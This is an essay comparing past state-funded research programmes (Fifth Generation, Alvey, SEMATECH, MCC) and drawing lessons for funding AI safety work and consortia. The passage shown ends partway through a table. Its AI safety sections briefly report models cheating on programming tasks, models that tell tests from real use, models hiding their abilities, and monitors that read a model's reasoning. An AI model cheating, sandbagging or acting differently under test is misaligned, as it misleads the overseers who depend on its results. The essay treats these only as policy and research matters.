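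Ueda traces some later programming languages to the project, including IBM's X10 for parallel computers, but warns that nobody can compare a project this large with what would have happened without it. Tick himself wondered whether it took a national project to create these networks, and proposed a permanent research institute instead. An institute might well have trained as many people for less money, since it would not have had to build five models of parallel computer.

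### Alvey's four fields

The Alvey Programme took its name from John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom who led the inquiry that proposed it. In April 1983 the government accepted his committee's argument that the task was too big for any single company, as Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, shows. The money went to four fields:

- software engineering, or better methods for writing large programs
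- very large scale integration, which means putting more components on a chip
- the "man-machine interface", such as displays and speech input
- "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which meant AI

AI researchers chose the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the term "artificial intelligence". The mathematician James Lighthill had written a very negative review of the field in 1973, and British AI research had suffered ever since.

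The British government paid about £200 million towards the Alvey Programme, and companies paid about £150 million. The Department of Trade and Industry provided £110 million of the public money, the research council for science and engineering £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. Companies normally paid half the cost of their own work, and the government paid the universities' costs in full. Companies generally had to work with each other and with universities to get the money.

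The government wanted Alvey to lead to products that British firms could sell abroad, but it would pay only for precompetitive research because Margaret Thatcher's ministers disliked subsidising anything close to the market. This left nobody responsible for turning results into products, and the programme did little to train more people, find users or attract patient investors. Georghiou (2018) makes this criticism in *To every thing there is a season*. He studied the programme while it was running, leading the official evaluation by the universities of Manchester and Sussex with Ken Guy from 1983 to 1990.

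Their team found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims. It had also created a large research community and a model for joint projects that the European Community copied in its ESPRIT programme. The AI work strengthened university research and gave British industry skills it had lacked. But few firms were willing or able to use the results, and academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which one person considered far inferior to the American alternative. GEC and Plessey, two of the leading participants, kept losing ground to competitors.

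Hardly anyone disputed that Alvey's commercial results were weak, but people drew different conclusions. The government had already called the programme a success in 1988 because it brought firms and universities together. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, argued that support for research works only when the economy makes it worthwhile to exploit the results, so tax and economic policy had to change too. This explanation puts much of the blame outside the programme he ran. *The Independent* newspaper concluded in 1991 that the government should support education and training but not try to create a new industry from a weak one.

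Georghiou's view has become more favourable. He points out that Microsoft was using object-oriented programming, one of Alvey's interests, 25 years later, and that an Alvey project at Racal helped with the mobile phone service it launched as Vodafone. Neither example is strong evidence, because researchers in several countries were developing object-oriented programming, and Racal won its mobile licence in 1982, before Alvey started. Oakley is probably right that research money alone could not rescue these firms, but subsidies closer to the market might not have rescued them either.

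### One approach or several

Britain spread its money across several technical approaches and Japan backed one, but Britain's programme did not produce more sales. Both programmes met most of their technical aims and trained people, and both lacked customers. The two countries' industries were too different for this comparison to show how widely to spread money, so a simple calculation is more useful.

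Suppose an agency has £50 million and five possible approaches to a problem. Extra money helps less and less, so each approach has a 20% chance of success with £10 million, 30% with £25 million and 40% with £50 million. The approaches succeed or fail independently. If the agency gives each one £10 million, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. Each approach also has a minimum sum below which it achieves nothing.

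| Minimum useful sum | Chance of a success with one approach | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 40% | 51% | 67% |
| £20 million | 40% | 51% | 0% |
| £40 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, an agency that prefers a single approach would need to believe that the approach has more than a 67% chance of success. In the last row, the agency has no choice. So the minimum sum matters at least as much as the agency's confidence in the approach it prefers.

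The minimum sum partly depends on how the agency designs the work. ¥54 billion could have paid for several groups writing software for ordinary machines, but not for five projects like ICOT's, each with its own computers and operating system. Shapiro suggested something similar for ICOT's future, with about 50 grants of ¥10 million a year to outside groups that wanted to use its software for their own problems. The grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, about 7% of the project's 1991 budget, and he expected a much higher return from them than from an application team inside ICOT.

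The calculation also assumes that the approaches fail independently. Suppose all five detect deception by reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, and that there is only a 50% chance that future models will still write readable reasoning. If they do, each approach has a 40% chance of working, and if they don't, none can work. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67% to 46%, barely better than one well-funded approach. An agency that counts its projects without checking what they have in common can overestimate how much it has spread its risk.

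When a field is young, a funder can spread its money across several laboratories that each concentrate on one technology. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, advised new research centres to keep to one technology, especially when people know little about it, because each part of the work then helps to explain the others. He had run ECRC, a similar laboratory in Europe, in this way. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* gave almost the opposite advice, warning that a single vision saves money but is risky in the earliest stages, when nobody knows which path will work. I think the two are compatible, because Gallaire was talking about one laboratory and the article about a whole industry.

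### What this means for AI safety

Ordinary computers made ICOT's hardware pointless in about ten years. AI safety research that depends on the details of one model can become outdated much sooner, even before the grant ends. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, but methods that depended least on a model's internal details tended to survive best.

Interpretability methods can carry over to new AI models even when the tools built with them do not. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label, such as a part that becomes active when the text mentions a particular bridge. Researchers train it on one model and generally need a new one for the next. Google DeepMind published a large set for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, then trained another for Gemma 3 in 2025. In March 2025 its interpretability team also reported that a simpler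 technique was better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A national programme that had put all its money into them in 2023 would have been in a difficult position.

Reading a model's written reasoning, by contrast, became important only after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so a rigid five-year plan from 2023 would have left it out. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers found that an older, weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. But in July more than 40 researchers from several companies and institutes warned that developers might switch to models that reason in a form people can't read. The approach is therefore worth funding now, but a research programme shouldn't depend on it.

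Filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model have carried over better from one model to the next. Anthropic tested such filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in May 2025 used them to protect the more capable Claude Opus 4 against requests for help with weapons. A filter processes text, so it doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It still needs retraining as attackers find new tricks, and it doesn't protect against a model that is trying to deceive its developer. Tests can also lose their value. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a good result on an old test may no longer mean much.

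A public programme should therefore ask each applicant which features of current models the work depends on, and compare the answers across the whole portfolio. It should also set money aside for repeating important results on new models. Japan spent about 5% of the Fifth Generation project's cost on moving its software to standard computers, after the machines were finished. For AI safety, I would guess that spending 10% or more of the budget on this every year is sensible. Where possible, researchers should write tools that run on several models from the start, just as ICOT should have written its software to run on standard computers from the start.

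Concentrating funding is still right where the minimum sum really is high. A secure laboratory for studying models that could help build weapons is one example, since one good laboratory is better than five cheap ones that thieves can break into. Concentration is also right where the subject doesn't change with each model. If an AI system writes software to control a power station, a mathematical proof can show that the software never exceeds a set temperature, whichever model wrote it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme concentrates on proof of this kind. The proof depends on an accurate description of the power station, but that description doesn't go out of date when a developer releases a new model.

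A small country can also reasonably concentrate its funding on one approach if other countries are funding the alternatives. It should check that they are, and that they will share the results. Otherwise several governments may choose the same fashionable approach and unintentionally concentrate their combined funding on it.

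## Getting competing companies to share research: SEMATECH

Britain's Alvey Programme paid companies to join research projects with their rivals. In 1987 the US chip industry went further and set up SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a joint research organisation with its own building, staff and budget. The federal government agreed to pay up to half the cost.

American chipmakers were losing their market to Japan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American factories got 80–90% of their wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, to the end of the production line. Japanese factories managed 98%, and they processed wafers two to three times as fast with the same equipment. A Defense Department task force compared the two countries on 25 chip products and processes and found Japan ahead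 in 12 and the United States in 5. Japan's lead worried officials who needed chips for weapons.

GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) lists 14 founding members, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Congress authorised up to $100 million a year for five years, provided the members paid at least half of the budget, so SEMATECH had about $200 million a year to spend. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the National Research Council's discussion of SEMATECH, doubted that it would have formed without the government. He thought public money made most of the companies feel they couldn't risk being left out.

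### Dues, borrowed engineers and a company-led board

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, a company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Members promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving, so no company could take the early results and immediately quit.

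Member companies lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, engineers who worked in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. These engineers were the main way technology reached the members, because they took what they had learned back to their own factories. To reassure members that they would not lose their best people, SEMATECH promised not to hire a borrowed engineer permanently unless the employer agreed. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, found that companies had to reward returning engineers, or the engineers left for competitors.

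Some borrowed staff also caused problems by promoting their own companies' pet projects, which had little to do with SEMATECH's plans. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, SEMATECH responded by setting up an investment council with open rules for awarding contracts.

Members also got the results early. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH licensed its own knowledge only to members for the first two years. After that, other US companies could license it for a small royalty.

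The member companies controlled the board, which chose the chief executive, and their engineers set the research priorities. DARPA oversaw the work for the government but had no vote on the board. The federal money came as grants, so SEMATECH could change its plans without renegotiating a contract. DARPA still had influence. In 1988 it would not sign an agreement until SEMATECH promised to provide a detailed operating plan and to do at least 20% of its research spending outside its own laboratory. Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but GAO found that it had not met by late 1989 because the Defense Department had not nominated the council's industry members.

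SEMATECH also helped the industry draw up *technology roadmaps*, shared forecasts of what chipmakers will need and when. For example, a roadmap might show that within four years factories will need machines that can draw lines 0.35 microns wide (a micron is a millionth of a metre), so equipment companies know what to build. Roadmaps can be wrong, though. SEMATECH later coordinated the move to larger wafers, and Moore reported complaints from suppliers who had built the new machines before chipmakers were ready to buy them.

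### Why the money moved to equipment suppliers

The first plan was to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on a model factory where members would develop better ways of making chips. IBM and AT&T contributed designs and processes for memory chips. But some members expected the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. They were also wary of each other. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, Spencer recalls an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet".

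The factory had another weakness. Chipmakers learn to reduce defects by making chips in large numbers, but SEMATECH could not sell chips, partly because its members did not want a new competitor. Moore said little could be done to improve manufacturing without running at full volume. Reason's *DRAM Scam*, by the trade lawyer Brink Lindsey, notes that SEMATECH reached its first target, making chips with lines 0.8 microns wide, in 1989, although companies had been selling such chips since 1986.

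In the same year, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow report that this spending rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a 1991 budget of $233 million.

SEMATECH's members could discuss equipment with their rivals because they all wanted more reliable machines, and a company could help improve a machine without revealing how it would use it. SEMATECH negotiated performance targets with suppliers, helped pay for development and tested the results, sometimes on members' production lines. Executives at 23 of 26 suppliers later told GAO that relations with the chipmakers had improved.

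The members also compared their performance without revealing much to each other. In *blind benchmarking*, each company submitted about 50 measures of its performance, and SEMATECH circulated the figures without names, so that each member recognised only its own. One member found it was paying more for electricity than any of the others and used the figures to get a lower price. By the early 1990s SEMATECH was holding over 200 meetings a year on manufacturing, and in many cases the members discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets.

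Helping suppliers did not always work. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, and GCA closed anyway. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure and blames the attempt to build a supply chain from American companies alone.

### The companies that left and the ones that could not afford to join

In January 1992, LSI Logic and Micron announced that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing advanced processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. The shift to supporting equipment companies gave most members something to share, but it ended the work these three had joined for.

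Small companies had different complaints. T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, said his engineers visited a supplier called Westech in 1989 and were not allowed near one of its machines. The next year, as an expert witness in a lawsuit, he saw a contract that required Westech to withhold the machine from non-members for a year. Rodgers also objected that members got expensive equipment free in exchange for testing it. Intel, for example, received $1.9 million in payments and a machine worth $1.5 million, together equal to 23% of its annual dues.

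Lindsey represented foreign clients in trade cases, so he had a reason to dislike SEMATECH, but he took these details from documents that Rodgers had seen in court. SEMATECH admitted the one-year rule and defended it, saying that members had paid for the technology. In 1991 it dropped the rule and kept only members' right to order new equipment first.

GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) surveyed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said they were too small to pay the minimum dues, and most had benefited slightly at best, though five thought SEMATECH was helping the industry at least moderately. But lower dues or open results might have weakened the consortium, since companies have little reason to pay for what outsiders get free.

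### After federal funding

Congress continued the grants after the first five years. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on them, and they ended in 1996. Moore put the total at about $850 million. He said SEMATECH's decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own".

SEMATECH refused to admit Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, but it later accepted companies from Asia and Europe and became International SEMATECH. Its national purpose was already unclear by 1992, when GAO noted that IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens and that American equipment companies needed Japanese customers. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American chipmakers ever joined.

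Intel left in 2015, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed, and SEMATECH became part of a New York state university. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* gives two explanations. Fewer companies were making the most advanced chips, so there were fewer to share the cost. A former member also blamed SEMATECH's move to a funding arrangement with New York State, which reduced the companies' authority. The second explanation has some support, because the same companies kept paying for joint research at Imec, a Belgian institute. Still, members had paid for SEMATECH without federal money for almost 20 years, so they evidently found it useful, but economists disagree about whether taxpayers got their money's worth.

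### The General Accounting Office's eight lessons

GAO reviewed SEMATECH every year and in 1992 drew eight lessons for other consortia:

1. Companies should lead the consortium and pay at least half of its costs.
2. Before it gets federal money, the consortium should assess the whole industry, including suppliers, and write a plan with realistic goals and milestones.
3. Senior executives from the member companies should help to set priorities and check progress.
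4. The consortium should improve long-term relations between manufacturers and their main suppliers, unless the structure of the industry makes this inappropriate.
5. It should favour projects that make the whole industry more efficient and that many companies can use.
6. Because the public is paying, it should consider giving smaller companies some access.
7. Nobody should assume that better technology will bring more jobs.
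8. The government should decide how or when its funding will end.

SEMATECH's officials objected that fixed plans would reduce flexibility, noting that the consortium had needed to change course in 1989. GAO replied that a consortium can revise its plan later. A better study at the start would also have revealed the suppliers' problems sooner, and SEMATECH might have built a cheaper factory. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of the factory it had built.

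For the eighth lesson, GAO suggested several rules for ending government funding. The government could stop when American manufacturers caught up with Japan, cut its share a little further below 50% each year, or continue until one of the largest members withdrew. Cutting the share each year is the easiest to apply because nobody has to agree on what counts as success.

The first lesson needs the most care when applied to AI safety. GAO argued that companies should lead a consortium meant to improve their competitive position, since they know their own weaknesses and want to fix them. A chipmaker loses money when its chips are faulty. But many harms from AI fall on people other than developers, so a board made up of developers may choose research that protects their reputations and neglect the rest. Developers should still have a large say in which tests are practical. The government should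 have votes on what the consortium studies, which DARPA did not have, and so should independent researchers.

### MCC, a consortium that began without federal money

Several of SEMATECH's members had already tried a private consortium. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) began in 1982, largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and its members included Motorola, National Semiconductor and Digital Equipment. Its first head was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. Like SEMATECH, MCC was based in Austin, but it worked on longer-term subjects, such as software, computer design and AI. Members paid only for the programmes they wanted.

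MCC expected to borrow many of its researchers from its member companies, as SEMATECH later did. Inman thought many of the people they offered were not good enough, so he hired heavily from outside. This helped the research but left fewer people to take the results back to the companies. One of MCC's best-known projects was Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down a huge number of everyday facts. Cyc had no obvious end date and became a separate company in the 1990s. MCC's board voted to close the consortium in 2000.

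MCC's record doesn't prove that a consortium needs public money, because SEMATECH also ran without it for years. Unlike MCC, SEMATECH worked on technology that members could use in two or three years, with staff who would soon return to the factory. That approach suits tests and security tools for AI. Research on how to control systems that don't exist yet is more like MCC's work, and companies will probably be slower to pay for it or use it.

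### What AI developers would share

The table sorts safety research by how willing frontier developers are likely to be to share it.

| Work | Likely to share | Likely to guard |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to run a test and score it | Bad results, and test questions that models might otherwise see in training |
| Incident data | What went wrong, if nobody can trace it to a company | Details that could lead to a lawsuit or reveal a product's design |
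| Security | Attackers' methods, and tricks that get round safeguards | Weaknesses they have not fixed, and their own defences |
| Alignment training | General findings, often after publication | Training data and exact methods |
| Interpretability | Tools, and results on small or public models | Access to the internals of their best models |

Test methods and security resemble SEMATECH's work on equipment, because every developer needs them and few customers choose a product because of them. Alignment training is closer to a chipmaker's manufacturing process. Training an assistant to follow instructions is a safety method, but it also produces much of what customers pay for, so a developer that shared its training methods in full would help its competitors sell their products.

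SEMATECH responded to this kind of secrecy by paying the suppliers that all its members used. In AI safety, the equivalents are independent testing organisations and the makers of testing software and secure computing equipment. For a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, a public programme could ask developers to agree on what the test must measure, then share the cost of building it with them. The developers would have to discuss their requirements but not how they train their models.

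Blind benchmarking would suit incident data, but anonymity would be harder to protect in a small group. SEMATECH began with 14 members, and there are perhaps half as many leading AI developers. If one of six companies reports far more break-ins than the others just after news of a break-in at a named company, everyone can guess which it is. A neutral body could collect the reports and publish only totals and causes.

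### What the existing AI consortia have shared

The main company consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they can share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate those models, and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a weapon. The Forum reports that members have exchanged safety procedures and collections of *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. They have also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

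This is the Forum's own account, and it doesn't give the number of exchanges or identify which safeguards improved as a result. The Forum is also much smaller than SEMATECH. The Forum's director told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to research and testing since its founding (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is about a twentieth of what SEMATECH spent in a year.

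Rivals have cooperated most readily against a common opponent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. But Meserole has said that members discuss only how to identify distillation, not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, adds that the Forum's members include neither SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, nor any start-ups.

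OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that they tested only publicly released models. They may have done this on legal advice, but a company would also hesitate to show a competitor an unreleased product.

The US government's consortium has published even less. The standards agency NIST started it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 member organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, broadened its remit to include promoting American AI, and set up six task groups, including one on testing methods and another on chemical and biological security. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

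NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said in July that work should resume "in earnest" in August 2026. It also limits members to one approved statement about the consortium and requires them to clear outside articles with NIST. Some secrecy is reasonable for a group that discusses biological weapons, but the group on documentation templates has little need for it. People can learn from SEMATECH's mistakes because GAO reported on it every year, and a public AI consortium should face the same scrutiny.

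### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two developers could probably pay jointly for a better test. If they agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat the delay as a limit on output, which can be illegal whatever the motive.

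Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

SEMATECH benefited from the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which required courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and limited the damages that ventures could owe if they notified the government. Congress later extended the law to joint production, and it still applies. Just Security argues that the law rarely helps AI developers because they need quick, informal contact between engineers, and asking the agencies for an opinion can take months. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors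 in late 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk, including theft of models, help with weapons and loss of the ability to shut a system down. It would cover both shared information and agreements to delay a release. Companies would have to prove good faith and tell the Justice Department before any joint delay. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors helped develop the proposal.

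The political argument is mostly about such delays. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to pass an exemption in September. That month four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

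A publicly funded research consortium can avoid most of this dispute. It would have a written agreement and a fixed list of projects, so it could notify the government under the 1984 law, and it could ask the Justice Department for an opinion while it was still hiring. The department can move quickly. According to ProMarket, it cleared several joint efforts to supply medicine and protective equipment on an expedited timetable during the COVID-19 pandemic. The consortium's rules should exclude discussion of prices, customers or release dates. Governments that want developers to coordinate releases should deal with that separately, so that a lawsuit about a delay doesn't stop the research.

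### Kevin Frazier's SEMATECH for AI

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a new consortium in his Fulcrum article *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*. Companies and the government would fund research that the market neglects, share the results widely and close the consortium when its mission is complete. Its subjects would include alternatives to large language models, tests of what models can do and general advances at the frontier. He argues that the consortium would reduce duplicated work, and that the government should not pick winners or micromanage.

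The proposal aims to copy SEMATECH's strengths, particularly private money and engineers on loan from member companies. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum paid SEMATECH's maximum dues of $15 million a year and the government matched the total, the consortium would have $180 million a year, far more than the Forum has spent. Inflation has more than halved the value of that maximum since 1987, so the consortium could ask for more.

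Frazier's choice of subjects is harder to defend. SEMATECH's members would not pool the processes they competed on, and a successor to today's language models would be the most valuable secret in the AI industry. Developers would probably contribute their second-best ideas, or none. Funding more capable systems could also make the safety problem worse. Of Frazier's subjects, only the tests closely resemble what SEMATECH's members managed to share.

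Frazier's history is also a little too favourable. SEMATECH did pick winners, including GCA, and at first it kept its results from outsiders. Frazier says that Intel saved $300 million for a cumulative payment of $17 million. Irwin and Klenow give $17 million as Intel's annual payment, and $200–300 million as Intel's own estimate of its savings. Over four years, Intel would have saved about three or four times what it paid, not the eighteen times that Frazier's figures imply.

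SEMATECH's members also shared a foreign rival, Japan, and a set of struggling suppliers. American AI developers compete mainly with each other, and their largest chip suppliers are doing extremely well. The closest they have to a shared threat like Japan is model copying, and they already cooperate against it without a subsidy. A government would get more for its money by matching developers' payments only for work they have not done together, such as a shared test of whether a model hides its abilities. The terms would include the right to publish the method and a matching rate that falls every year.

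## Measuring what public money added: the studies of SEMATECH

American chipmakers recovered after SEMATECH began. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) concluded that such a consortium can improve an industry's technology, but that it was unclear whether this would work elsewhere. But the dollar fell at about the same time, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement also set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and the market moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American companies were stronger. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

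The timing also makes it harder to credit SEMATECH with the rise in American chip shipments. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that shipments were already rising substantially in September 1987, a month after SEMATECH was founded. He attributed the rise partly to Japanese companies cutting production under the trade agreement. The agreement had at first quadrupled some memory chip prices in the United States overnight.

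A comparison of the industry before and after 1987 is weak evidence of what public money added. An evaluator has to estimate what chipmakers would have done without SEMATECH. The best-known attempt compares SEMATECH's members with American chip companies that never joined.

### Commitment and sharing

Irwin and Klenow started from two explanations of what a research consortium does.

Under the *commitment hypothesis*, members promise to pay for research that helps the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to its rivals. Suppose a dozen farms lie along a ditch that floods. Each farmer would rather someone else cleared it, so little of it gets cleared. If they all sign an agreement to pay for a digger, they clear more of it.

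Under the *sharing hypothesis*, members stop duplicating each other's research. Similarly, if farmers each own a combine harvester and use it for two weeks a year, they can sell most of the machines, share the rest, and harvest the same wheat for less money.

The two explanations have opposite implications for whether a government should subsidise the group. If the explanation is commitment, any member can leave and let the others pay, so a subsidy may be what holds the group together. If it is sharing, each member saves money, so companies should be willing to do it without help. They only need a rule that everyone pays a minimum, which they can write themselves.

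The hypotheses also predict different effects on members' research spending. Commitment can raise it by at most the dues they paid, which were 1% of sales, or about $100 million a year, while sharing lowers it. Both may happen at once, so a study can measure only the net change.

Officials expected SEMATECH to increase research. Webre estimated that chipmakers spent only $200–300 million a year on improving their manufacturing, and equipment makers another $500 million. SEMATECH's planned budget of $250 million would raise the total by about a third. He thought the consortium's work would probably add to the companies' own, because they would not have spent as much without it.

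### The formula, worked through

Irwin and Klenow put the sharing hypothesis into a formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + subsidy rate) × usefulness × pooled contributions

*Effective research* is all the research a company benefits from, whoever did it. The subsidy rate is 1 if the government adds a dollar for every dollar members pay. *Usefulness* is how much of its own research spending a company can replace with a dollar of SEMATECH's. If usefulness is 0.1, a dollar SEMATECH spends replaces ten cents of the company's own spending.

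Take 14 identical members, each with sales of $1 billion and a research budget of $100 million. (SEMATECH's real members spent about 10% of sales on research before they joined.)

1. Each pays 1% of its sales, or $10 million, so the members' pool is $140 million.
2. The government matches this, and the consortium spends $280 million.
3. The consortium's research is worth $280 million × usefulness to each member. The company already had as much research as it wanted, so it cuts its own by that amount.
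4. Its total spending, including dues, therefore changes by $10 million minus $280 million × usefulness.

Irwin and Klenow's estimates centre on a fall in total research of about 1.4% of sales, or $14 million here. So $280 million × usefulness must equal $24 million, which makes usefulness about 0.086.

| Usefulness | Value of the pool to one member | Its own research after joining | Its total, with dues |
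|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| 0.086 | $24 million | $76 million | $86 million |
| 0.2 | $56 million | $44 million | $54 million |
| 0.36 | $100 million | None | $10 million |

At 0.036 a member only breaks even. At 0.36 it would close its own laboratories. No member did, so the true figure must be well below 0.36.

Without the government's match, the pool would be $140 million. By the same formula, at a usefulness of 0.086, it would replace $12 million of a member's own research, and the member would save $2 million after dues instead of $14 million. If sharing fully explains the members' savings, most of those savings came from taxpayers.

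The example does make the pool too big. Dues stopped at $15 million however large the company, and SEMATECH's real budget was about $200 million. The members in Irwin and Klenow's data had average sales of about $3.5 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4% means that each saved about $48 million after paying its dues. To save that much, each company must have cut its own research by about 30 cents for every dollar SEMATECH spent. That is possible if the companies had been duplicating a great deal of work, but otherwise the estimate is too large.

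### What Irwin and Klenow found

They used the published accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, which gave them 689 *firm-years* (one company in one year). They included only companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded IBM, AT&T and the other large electronics companies. Only six of the 14 founding members were in the sample: Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic.

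Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but many non-members were new companies, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past, and allowed for its age, its research the year before and events that affected the whole industry in a given year.

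On this comparison, membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. The result held with Intel left out or with a different starting year. For the six members in 1991, a fall of 1.4 points amounted to about $300 million less research spending a year, or 9% of all research spending by the 71 companies.

They also wrote to all 14 current and former members and asked whether joining had changed their research spending. Five replied. Three said it had made no difference and two said they now spent less.

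Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured sharing. If so, a fall in members' spending would be efficient, because they would be getting the same knowledge for less money, but it would also weaken the argument for the subsidy.

The $300 million looks too high beside Webre's figures. He thought all American chipmakers together spent that much on manufacturing research in 1987, and SEMATECH worked almost entirely on manufacturing. Sales grew between 1987 and 1991, and the companies may have counted their research differently, but it is hard to believe that six companies cut that much from manufacturing research alone.

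The other results are weaker. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to non-members, but if the benefit came from sharing research, profits should have risen only by the amount members saved on research, about 1.4 points. Most of the rise must have come from something else, such as the demand for microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment in factories. Productivity swung so much from year to year that they could not tell whether SEMATECH affected it.

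Irwin and Klenow acknowledged two limits of their method. First, it compares members with non-members, so it misses any effect SEMATECH had on both. According to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the consortium's own final report, companies outside it benefited significantly. If those companies also cut their research, the true fall was larger than the estimate. Second, companies chose whether to join, and those that expected to save the most had the most reason to. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size was too weak a predictor to help.

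### Flamm and Wang's reply

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) went back to the original data, some of which Irwin and Klenow gave them along with their code, but could not reproduce many of the published numbers. Two sets of columns in the main table were swapped, so the figures for research as a share of sales were actually for research as a share of assets. One estimate, a fall of 1.04 points, came out as 0.01 when they ran it again, apparently because someone had forgotten to convert it to a percentage.

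That estimate counted every company equally. A matching estimate that gave more weight to companies with more assets still showed a fall of 1.5 points. If the result is real, the large members account for most of it.

The sample had problems too. Of the 71 companies, 12 did not make chips at all, and 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors. Another 10 designed chips but left the manufacturing to others, so they had little reason to do the kind of research SEMATECH did. All six members sold a broad range of chips, and the data contained only about five similar companies that had not joined.

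Flamm and Wang then sorted the companies by type, added 46 more and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their estimates of how much membership changed research spending, in percentage points of sales.

| Companies compared | Data to | Larger companies count more | All count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of a broad range of chips | 1993 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
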